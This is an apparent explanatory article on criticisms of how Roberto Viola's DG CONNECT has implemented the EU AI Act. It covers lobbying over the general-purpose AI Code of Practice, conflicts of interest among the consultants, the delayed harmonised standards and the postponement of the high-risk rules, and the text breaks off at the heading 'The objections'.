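# Criticisms of Roberto Viola's implementation of the EU AI Act, and his replies

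## What is Roberto Viola responsible for under the AI Act?

Roberto Viola is the Italian civil servant who heads DG CONNECT, the European Commission's department for digital policy. The department contains the AI Office and carries out much of the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Some critics say that AI companies had too much influence on the code of practice meant to guide them, and that later delays to the law weaken the protection it was meant to provide. Companies complain that the rules leave them unsure what to do. Many also doubt that the AI Office is big enough to enforce the law. These criticisms apply to Viola himself only as far as the decisions are his, and he decides less than headlines about the Commission's "tech chief" imply.

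### His career and his department

Viola trained as an electronic engineer. He worked at the European Space Agency from 1985 to 1999, then moved to AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator, and ran its staff as Secretary General from 2005 to 2012, according to the European Commission's *Roberto Viola* (2025), his official biography. While at AGCOM, he chaired two European groups, one of telecoms regulators in 2007 and one on radio spectrum policy in 2010. He joined DG CONNECT as deputy head in 2012 and has been Director-General, its most senior official, since 2015. He had by then spent years in a system where national authorities apply European rules and coordinate with one another, which is roughly how the AI Act treats most AI systems.

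Viola appears to still be Director-General in December 2026. The latest dated evidence is from 1 October 2026, when an Italian agency report, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Tlc*, quoted him under that title. AI is only one of his responsibilities, and in that report he was speaking about fibre networks and a proposed telecoms law.

According to the European Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology*, DG CONNECT enforces the EU's rules on online platforms, digital markets and AI, but it also funds digital technology and works to make Europe a leading continent in AI innovation. The officials who police AI companies therefore answer to the same Director-General as officials who want more AI companies in Europe. This is one reason to ask whether enforcement should be moved elsewhere, and Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026)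 reported a call to do so. As a safeguard, Commission staff in management posts, including Viola, publish information on, and minutes of, every meeting they hold with lobbyists and other interest representatives.

### The two sets of duties

Most of the arguments about the AI Act concern two groups of rules, which differ in what they cover and in who enforces them.

One group of rules covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products. A provider (the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of some open-source models have lighter duties.

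Providers of the most capable models have extra duties, because the Act treats those models as carrying "systemic risk", a large-scale risk specific to models of that class. In *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), Tristan Marcelin, a researcher at the European Parliament, gives the examples of harm to democratic processes and to public or economic security. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can also designate models. The provider must then assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and attack, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The Act describes these duties in fairly abstract terms, and the Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, spells them out. Providers can follow the code to show that they comply, and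 those that don't sign it must show compliance in some other way.

The other group covers high-risk systems, which are classified by their use rather than by the underlying model. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive areas, and the European Commission's *AI Act*, a public summary of the law, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides whether someone gets a loan. Annex I lists existing product laws, such as those on medical devices, and an AI system can count as high-risk when it is a safety component in a product they cover, as in robot-assisted surgery. A provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and security. It must also check the system against these requirements before selling it. For most Annex III uses the provider may do this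 check itself, while for many products an outside body does it.

The Act requires a CV sorter to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. Harmonised standards are supposed to provide such details. European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. A company can comply without them, but it then has to work out for itself what the law requires, and a regulator may disagree.

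Outside these two groups, the Act bans some practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images, and requires transparency in certain other cases, but it sets no rules for most AI systems.

### The timetable

The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, postpones the rules for high-risk systems. These rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 for Annex III uses and in August 2027 for products under Annex I.

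| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans apply |
| July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code of Practice |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose AI models apply; deadline for member states to name their authorities |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the AI Omnibus |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce the general-purpose rules begin |
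| December 2026 | A ninth ban applies, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems under Annex III apply |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems under Annex I apply |

The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change, so complaints about "the delay" are about high-risk systems.

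### Who decides what

Only the Commission can propose EU laws of this kind. A department such as DG CONNECT prepares the text, but the commissioners, who are politicians, decide whether to put it forward. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of national ministers, then amend and adopt it. For example, the Commission's Omnibus proposal did not contain the ninth ban, which Parliament and the Council added during their negotiations.

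The politician above Viola is Henna Virkkunen, Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy since December 2024. She answers for the policy to the other institutions. She must also report each year on the Commission's progress in simplifying, implementing and enforcing its rules, and the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement* announces one such report. Viola runs the department that does the work. Below him is the AI Office, whose first head was Lucilla Sioli, a Commission official who took charge in 2024. Commissioners and spokespeople normally speak for the Commission, so an official answer to a critic is often theirs and is weak evidence of what Viola himself would say.

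The AI Office is part of the Commission, with no separate legal existence, rather than an independent regulator. The Act defines it as the "Commission's function" of contributing to the implementation and supervision of the law. The Office asks companies for documents on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission decides on fines for model providers.

The Commission alone enforces the Act for general-purpose models. For AI systems, including most high-risk ones, Marcelin describes enforcement as mainly national. Each member state must name at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority. The notifying authority approves outside bodies to test systems. These "notified bodies" must be independent of the companies whose systems they assess. Once a system is on sale, the market surveillance authority can demand documents, evaluate the system and impose fines.

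Member states have been slow to name their national authorities and single points of contact. The deadline was 2 August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of contacts covered only eight of the 27 countries. On 18 November 2026, member states told the AI Board about their work on appointing market surveillance authorities, among other things, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

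Viola cannot order any of these authorities to act. The AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, can do little more than advise and coordinate. A scientific panel of independent experts supports the AI Office and national authorities that ask for help, while an advisory forum includes industry, civil society and academia. EU data protection law also relies on national authorities, but it requires them to cooperate on cross-border cases through a set procedure. Marcelin cites researchers who worry that the AI Act's reliance on national authorities could lead to uneven enforcement across the EU.

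However, the Omnibus, as the Commission proposed it, would somewhat increase Viola's share of the enforcement, and of the blame if enforcement fails. The AI Office would also supervise AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, and systems where one company makes both the general-purpose model and the product on top of it, such as a chatbot from a company that trains its own model.

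### Which decisions are his

The complaint about enforcement of the rules on general-purpose AI models applies most directly to Viola. His department supervises the models, and no national authority can step in if it does so badly. Critics can fairly question how he deploys his staff and how hard they press the companies. But he does not set the EU's budget, so the commissioners, and the Parliament and Council, which approve it, are partly responsible for any shortage of posts.

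Viola's department, DG CONNECT, is also largely responsible for the Code of Practice. Its AI Office organised the process and decided how companies and other groups could take part, so DG CONNECT is the right body to answer complaints about unequal access to the drafting. Independent experts chaired the working groups and drafted the text, so Viola is not necessarily responsible for weak passages in the code.

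Responsibility for postponing the high-risk rules is shared. Commissioners proposed the postponement and legislators enacted it. A director-general who disagreed could argue against it internally but could not stop it. The Commission cited late standards as a reason, and CEN and CENELEC were responsible for writing those. Critics could argue that DG CONNECT still bears some responsibility, since the Commission requested the standards and also had to give companies its own guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

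 That part of the delay does belong to Viola's department.

Other criticisms have little to do with Viola. In June 2026 the Commission made Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, its special envoy for industrial AI. Stan (2026), in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire*, reported that critics objected that this gave industry lobbyists influence over policy, weeks after Siemens had helped to roll back parts of the AI Act. As the headline indicates, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's President, chose Snabe. The member states are to blame for the missing national authorities.

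### What he said in September 2024

Viola gave his view of the AI Act a month after it entered into force, in a Euronews interview by Romane Armangau titled *AI needs no more rules, says EU Commission tech chief*. Asked what more the EU needed to do about AI, he talked first about investment in computing infrastructure and "AI factories" where start-ups, researchers and established industries could work together. He wanted smaller companies to adopt AI and regulation to be straightforward while still protecting citizens. He then said, "I don't think additional AI regulation is needed." He said the EU had a very comprehensive act, which it now had to apply. For that act and the EU's laws on digital services, digital markets and data, he said, "the priority should be enforcing those rules that exist."

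He told Armangau that he had expected skilled people to be hard to find, but the Commission had received hundreds of applications. He joked that people wanted to work on the "right side of the force". He said the first recruits to the AI Office were starting to arrive.

It is unclear how much these remarks committed Viola to. He opposed additional regulation, but a law that postpones existing duties is not obviously additional regulation. He prefaced the remark about enforcement with "for the time being", and elsewhere in the interview he described the next five years as a time for refining what the EU had built and using it to make Europe more competitive. He was also speaking before Virkkunen took office, and a civil servant cannot bind future commissioners. Still, he named enforcement as the priority when the Act's original dates were already law and known to everyone in his position,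 and he did not suggest that the high-risk rules might need more time. Fourteen months later, the Commission proposed delaying those rules, and his department did the preparatory work for the proposal.

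## Did AI companies have too much influence on the Code of Practice?

Complaints that AI companies had too much say in the Code of Practice began before the Code existed. In July 2024, a group of members of the European Parliament (MEPs) signed a letter objecting to a Commission plan to "initially involve only interested providers" of general-purpose models. The signatories included Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the AI Act. ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024) reported that the MEPs feared companies would define the practices "on their own terms" and wanted civil society, academics and other businesses involved too.

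The AI Office opened the drafting to other groups, although the law did not require it to. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, notes that under Article 56 of the Act the Office "may encourage" them to take part. The debate since then has been about how much their participation mattered.

### From the first draft to the final text

Drafting of the Code began in September 2024. The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text. According to the European Commission, participants could comment at the groups' meetings or in writing within two weeks. Nine experts wrote the safety and security chapter, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former MEP. The chapter was published as Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

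The drafters produced three drafts before the final version. Participants were commenting on the first by December 2024, and the second came out on 19 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, had two commitments for all providers and 16 more for providers of models with systemic risk. The drafters also dropped performance indicators and tightened the reporting commitments instead. The final text was due by 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July, three weeks before the duties on general-purpose models began to apply.

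The final Code has three chapters. Under the transparency chapter, providers fill in a standard form describing their model. The copyright chapter commits them to respect paywalls and machine-readable opt-outs when they collect data from the web, and to give rights-holders a way to complain. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and most of the disputes over whether the Code was watered down concern this chapter.

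By August 2026 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*. Meta had announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

### Who could talk to the drafters

Two campaign groups that monitor corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation of the drafting in April 2025. They interviewed insiders, several anonymously, and read lobbying papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* accuses the companies of using "structural advantages" to weaken the Code.

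Over 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest in taking part, and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. Model providers could attend the same meetings as everyone else, and the Office also invited them to separate workshops with the chairs. The reported list of invitees included fifteen US companies, nearly half of the total, as well as European developers such as Mistral AI.

The other 350 or so organisations had no access to these workshops. Sources told the investigators that participants never received the minutes, despite a commitment to share them. In the larger meetings, participants had to submit questions beforehand through Slido, an online tool where others could upvote them, and the AI Office would normally consider the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during the meetings. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom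 of expression, said they could only react with emojis. These restrictions are hard to reconcile with the Commission's description of participants commenting at meetings, unless the Commission was counting upvoted questions as comments.

Some participants also faced smaller obstacles. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked people up afterwards to find allies. The deadline for requesting a speaking slot sometimes passed before participants had received the document under discussion. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and van der Geest said officials told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

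Not everyone thought this was unfair. Jimmy Farrell, of the think tank Pour Demain, told the investigators that it could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not require the Office to include civil society. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reported that some groups praised the process as inclusive but found it fast and technically demanding. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed the model developers. The other participants did heavily outnumber the developers, but they were not in the separate workshops.

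Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the accusation, telling Euronews that nobody had enjoyed "structural favouring" and that everyone had an equal chance to take part through "the same channels", as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. Whether the first claim is true depends on what counts as favouring. The second is hard to accept if the separate workshops took place as described, because the other participants had no access to workshops open only to providers. A better defence would have been that the drafters needed to question the companies in detail, because the companies had to carry out the Code and knew the most about their own models. That would justify the workshops, but not withholding their minutes.

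Viola does not appear to have answered the complaint publicly himself. His Euronews interview predates the drafting. In his October 2025 remarks on implementing the AI Act, covered by Eunews' *Media and AI, Viola (DG Connect)* (2025), he did not discuss how the Code was written.

### How discrimination became an optional risk

The best-documented change that companies wanted concerns discrimination. The safety chapter specifies which risks providers should look for, so they may not assess a risk at all if it is removed from the mandatory list.

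The first draft listed large-scale discrimination as one of six types of systemic risk, alongside dangers such as cyber offences and loss of control of a model, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Some civil society groups wanted this category broadened. In its submission on the draft (CDT, 2024), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, argued that the drafters should remove the words "large-scale", because discrimination against a small minority might otherwise get less attention. It also objected to covering only "illegal" discrimination, because it was unclear how anti-discrimination law applied to the technology.

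The second draft introduced a weaker category of "additional risks for consideration" but kept large-scale, illegal discrimination among the mandatory risks. Google and Microsoft then argued, in identical wording, for moving discrimination to the optional category. The experts did so in the third draft, which required a provider to select the risk for full assessment only if the provider itself judged it reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model.

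In March 2025, the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, to protest that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They said they had never intended this. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, and in their view a voluntary code could not narrow a law that Parliament and the Council had agreed.

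Civil society groups and academics, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and Article 19, sent Virkkunen a letter too, titled *Civil society’s urgent warning*. They objected that the drafters had also made it optional to assess the risks of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. They then went through the drafters' published reasons for the change.

One reason the drafters built on safety frameworks that "many companies are already using" was to make compliance as easy as possible. The signatories replied that only one of the frameworks the drafters cited made a serious attempt to address human rights, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination.

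Another argument was that discrimination arises more clearly in a finished product than in the underlying model, so the rules for AI systems and other EU laws would deal with it. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) tested this claim against those laws and found gaps. A product can contain a very capable model and still fall outside the high-risk rules. Even when the rules cover it, its maker has to address only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by providing technical information, and the maker usually can't rebuild a model that another company trained.

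The third reason was that the drafters read the Act as covering only risks that result from a model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A weak model can discriminate too, so on this reading discrimination is not a systemic risk. The Act's definition of systemic risk gives this reading some support, because it refers to high-impact capabilities. But the definition also lists effects on fundamental rights, and the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination. CDT also cited research in which larger language models understood African-American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers, which suggests that some discrimination grows with capability.

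In the final Code, the experts partly reversed the change. Providers must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of them, but providers must also look for other systemic risks, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) confirms that they have to consider risks to fundamental rights. The final Code therefore protects against discrimination less than the first draft did, but more than the third. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), Bruna Martins dos Santos of the human rights group WITNESS called the result more balanced than the drafts, but still thought that private interests had come before civil society's requests on fundamental rights.

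### Outside testing and copyright

People who work on AI safety also objected. Risto Uuk, head of EU policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Commission was trying to be business-friendly but was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech". This criticism concerns the Commission's general direction and does not identify a clause that a company got changed.

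Critics disagreed about the third draft's rules on external evaluation, in which independent assessors examine a model so that the public does not have to rely on the developer's own tests. CDT thought the draft strengthened the requirement, since providers of the riskiest models needed an outside assessment before release. But it objected that assessors had to examine only the risks the provider had already identified, so a company could keep discrimination out of the assessment by not selecting it. WITNESS thought the draft moved away from outside evaluation as the default. It later welcomed the independent testing and audits in the final Code, but regretted that the requirement was not stronger.

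The third draft also did less to promote openness. The second had encouraged providers to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with sensitive parts removed, while the third required them to publish only what was necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risks.

The industry apparently lobbied harder on copyright than on external evaluation. A non-profit representative told the investigators that the industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The early drafts would have made providers carry out due diligence on the copyright status of datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected that such measures would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft only required providers to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". A ban on uses of the model that infringe copyright likewise became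 a commitment to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

### The companies' complaint

Many companies thought the Code was too strict. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a lobbying paper, and its chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. Complaints also came from Europe, where twelve digital associations called the third draft an "encouraging - but still insufficient" step, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*, and still found the reporting duties too heavy.

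*European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Andrews) reports that Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby group, said the final text was still too prescriptive and went beyond the Act. He acknowledged that the safety measures were more streamlined, but said the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse. If he is right, the final version was less favourable to the companies on copyright than the third draft.

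Companies did not all want the same things either. Hugging Face, which was later on the list of workshop invitees, warned in *EU AI Act*, its response to the first draft, that the drafters' chosen categories would draw effort away from risks better supported by recent evidence. That warning is closer to the civil society position than to Google's.

Objections from both sides make it hard to argue that the industry simply wrote the Code, but they do not prove that the drafters found a fair balance. The companies had not yet signed, and a company has reason to call any rule excessive while it is still negotiating.

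### Did the access change the text?

The evidence that access was unequal is good, even though campaigners collected it and some of their sources were anonymous. The separate workshops are the main evidence, and Regnier did not address them in his reply, as Euronews reported it. The evidence that unequal access changed the Code is much weaker.

Google and Microsoft asked for a specific change and the drafters then made it, as one would expect if lobbying worked. But the papers that show the request went to member states, so they are evidence of coordinated lobbying through national governments, which the companies could have done without any workshops. The companies may well have made the same request to the chairs in person, and the minutes would help to establish whether they did.

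The drafters' explanation is also plausible, because an expert could reach the narrow legal reading without help from a company, but it is incomplete. The argument from convenience is more revealing, because there the drafters openly adapted the Code to what companies already did. They had a strong reason to do so because the Code is voluntary. One civil society representative said it would be "a joke" if the providers did not sign. The threat not to sign probably gave the companies more power than the workshops did, and they would have had that power even under a perfectly equal procedure.

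Political pressure is another possible cause. In February 2025, a week after Meta and Google had criticised the Code, Virkkunen promised that it would not create "any extra burden". The third draft followed a month later. The US government's letter against the Code became public only in late April, so it probably doesn't explain that draft, though it might have affected the final one.

After March, fundamental rights returned to the risks that providers must consider, even though the lawmakers and most of the civil society groups had been shut out of the provider workshops. Their letters probably helped, and the late workshop for civil society may have too. Outsiders could evidently influence the text, but they had to protest publicly to a commissioner to do it.

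The last weeks of drafting look worse for the Commission. In a letter that Andrews quotes, five MEPs, including Benifei, alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute removals of public transparency measures and weaker provisions on risk. They asked how it could defend this when Parliament had not been consulted on the changes, "while most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft". If that report is accurate, companies could respond to the final changes but Parliament could not. However, the MEPs did not show that any provider asked for the removals. Benifei also said the negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* records that he and Michael McNamara, who also signed the letter, welcomed the Code as timely and practical.

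Companies that signed the Code are still involved through a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that is meant to support consistent implementation. In a study published in August 2026 and summarised by CircleID, Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón argue that large technology companies are becoming "co-stewards" of the rules because regulators depend on their expertise and infrastructure. This is an interpretation, and the AI Office keeps its power to enforce the law. If Oleart and Flores Moleón are right, equal access will probably become an issue again whenever the Code is updated.

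### The complaint about the consultants

The AI Office hired a consortium to help run the process, made up of two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). All three had ties to companies the Code would cover. Wavestone helped deploy Microsoft's Copilot in French companies and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, while already working on the Code. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells services based on several providers' models. CEPS's corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

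In June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* reports their argument that EU rules required the Commission to reject a contractor with a vested commercial interest. They also told Table.Media that the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions (*GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025).

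The ties are real, but it is less clear whether they broke a rule. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied conflicts of interest for the European Parliament, told the campaigners that the Commission has wide discretion and that ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. He considered the arrangement "not illegal" but possibly a political problem. Much of the consultants' work was organisational, such as preparing meetings and handling communications. Insiders said the consultants also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. A biased summary could have affected the text, but the campaigners did not produce an example of one.

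The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, does not seem to have published a decision on the complaint. It was not among the three continuing AI inquiries she listed when she presented her office's annual report for 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. She may have closed the case or never opened an inquiry, so the complaint remains an allegation.

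### The energy inquiry

One of the three inquiries concerns the Code. The Act requires providers to document how much energy their models consume. If they don't know the figure, they can estimate it from the computing resources they used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. But the Code lets a provider omit the figure if it lacks "critical information from compute or hardware provider", as quoted by the Green Software Foundation.

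Sergey Lagodinsky, a German MEP who had worked on the Act, called this a loophole in a letter to Virkkunen in July 2025 (Bertuzzi, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*, 2025). The Commission told him that it could only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not amend it. He complained to the Ombudsman in October (Bertuzzi, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*, 2025). Anjinho opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*, 2026).

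The European Ombudswoman asked the Commission to address the energy rules and to explain why it believed it could not assess individual parts of the Code (*Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). She wanted a first meeting by 20 March, and the inquiry was still open when she presented the annual report. Nothing made public in the case shows that companies asked for the exemption. The Commission's answer still matters for Viola's department, because if the Commission cannot correct a single passage that conflicts with the Act, its only remedy would seem to be rejecting the whole Code. It had good reason not to do that, since the providers' duties were about to begin.

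## Was delaying the high-risk rules a fair answer to legal uncertainty?

Most companies that make or use AI don't train general-purpose models, so the Code of Practice matters little to them. In 2025 they were more worried about the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. A firm selling software that ranks job applicants knew the software would need "appropriate" accuracy, but the harmonised standards meant to explain the term did not exist yet. EAIF's *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025), a position paper on the problems of European AI start-ups and smaller firms, argued that even if the standards arrived in the first half of 2026, providers would have only a couple of months to prepare.

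Companies also complained about who would interpret the rules. Allied for Startups' *AFS' Position on the Digital and AI Omnibus Proposals* objected to overlapping obligations and "fragmented guidance" on the grounds that they could divert time and money from innovation. A company selling in several countries may face a different market surveillance authority in each, and without a common standard those authorities could easily disagree about what is appropriate.

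Some businesses asked for a "two-year clock-stop". Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, said the Commission should consider a pause. *EU Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that Germany and the Czech Republic asked for one year, with the duties starting only after the standards had come out.

In September 2025 the Commission seemed to rule out a delay. Yvo Volman, a director in Viola's department, told a European Parliament committee that an "overall moratorium" on the Act was "not on the table", as Kroet reported in *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*. Two months later the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. Volman's statement was literally accurate, because the bans and the duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule, but it gave companies good reason to keep preparing for the original August 2026 deadline.

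### Why the standards were late

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write the standards by April 2025. The Act was still under negotiation then, and the EU did not publish the final text until July 2024, so the drafters spent the first year writing standards for a law that could still change. In the second quarter of 2025 the Commission adopted a new request and moved the deadline to August 2026. These dates come from *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), a presentation the drafting committee gave to national officials in September 2025.

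The new deadline for the standards fell in the same month that the rules were due to apply. Even a standard delivered on time would have been too late, because the Commission has to check each one against the Act before companies that follow it are presumed to comply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the presumption applies only once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. In the same month that Volman ruled out a general pause, the committee told the officials that it expected to deliver the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, which would be too late for companies.

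The committee said the standards were late because they were technically complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, also described heated disputes over working methods, participation rules and governance. He thought these reflected a conflict between meeting the August 2026 deadline and getting standards that were sound and widely supported.

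In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up their work on the standards. A draft normally goes through a public consultation, called the Enquiry, and then a Formal Vote. They decided that a draft could skip the vote if the Enquiry went well, and that the drafters would deal with remaining comments in the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. It saves time, but companies may have to follow a first version that its drafters already plan to revise.

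The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises itself to comply, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it started to give a presumption of compliance on 14 October. The Annex III rules were originally due to apply ten weeks earlier. The committee's planned standards also cover risk management, cybersecurity, datasets and bias, which are closer to what a maker of recruitment software needs to know about its product.

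Viola's department seems partly responsible for this. CEN and CENELEC plan and write the standards, but the AI Office sits in on the working groups and continuously assesses whether the drafts meet the Commission's request, so it must have seen the delay coming. The Commission also set a deadline that left companies no time to use the standards, and it was late with its own guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The Act required the guidelines by 2 February 2026, but they were still a draft in June, when the law firm Arthur Cox summarised them.

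The drafting of the standards, like that of the Code, has raised a question of openness. On 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudswoman, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The committee includes consumer groups and NGOs as well as companies, and it has a task group on inclusiveness. But its membership still matters a good deal, because a standard that defines "appropriate" accuracy will settle much of what the law means in practice.

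### From the proposal to the law

In November 2025, the Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to its own decision that standards, or substitutes such as guidelines, were ready to help companies. The rules would apply to Annex III systems six months after that decision and to Annex I products twelve months after it. If the Commission made no such decision, the rules would apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028.

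The Commission's proposal was attractive because nobody would have to comply before the standards existed. But companies could not have known the date until about six months ahead, even though the proposal was meant to reduce uncertainty. The Commission would also have controlled when the law took effect, and could have delayed it by being slow with its own guidelines. Parliament wanted fixed dates instead, and the final law uses the two that the Commission had proposed as the latest possible ones.

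Negotiators reached a political agreement in early May 2026. Parliament approved the text on 16 June, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The original rules for Annex III systems would have begun to apply six days later.

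In the law's preamble, the legislators say they set new dates because standards and guidance were late and member states were slow to appoint national authorities. They argue that keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs too much. They also say they want to make compliance easier "without reducing the level of protection".

Besides moving dates, the law narrows the definition of a "safety component", so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not normally make the product high-risk. This probably reduces uncertainty, because some manufacturers could not tell whether they were covered. The law also lets smaller companies use a simpler form of quality management. Legislators moved the requirements for machinery from the AI Act to the EU's machinery law, under which the Commission must write equivalent requirements that apply by August 2028. Machine manufacturers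 therefore know which law they will have to follow, but not yet the exact wording of its AI requirements.

### One recruitment tool, three timetables

Suppose a company starts selling a CV-screening tool to private employers in January 2027. Recruitment is an Annex III use, so the tool is high-risk. The company's obligations depend on which timetable applies.

| Timetable | When the rules start | What happens to the tool |
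|---|---|---|
| Original Act | 2 August 2026 | It must comply before it goes on sale |
| Commission's proposal | Six months after the Commission decides that support is ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | It is exempt if the rules have not started by January 2027, unless its design later changes significantly |
| Adopted law | 2 December 2027 | It is exempt unless its design changes significantly after that date |

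Under the original Act, the company would have had to meet all the high-risk requirements with a harmonised standard for quality management and perhaps nothing else to guide it. It could still have complied by working out for itself what the Act required, but it would have risked an authority disagreeing.

Under the adopted law, the company gets more than an extra sixteen months. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. The original Act had the same exemption, but with a cut-off in August 2026, so a tool launched in January 2027 would have had to comply. The legislators moved the cut-off along with the start date. They also explained in the preamble that once one unit of a system is lawfully on the market, the provider can keep selling others of the same type and model after the deadline, so the company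 could sell its tool in 2030 without ever having met the requirements.

However, if the tool is intended for public authorities, its provider and the authorities using it must comply by 2 August 2030. Software also changes often, and a new version of the model that ranks applicants might well count as a significant change, which would bring the tool under the law. But this gives the company a reason to argue that the change isn't significant, or to put off such improvements. Applicants keep their rights under discrimination and data protection law, though someone whom the tool wrongly rejected may find it hard to prove their case if the provider had no duty to keep logs.

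### The objections

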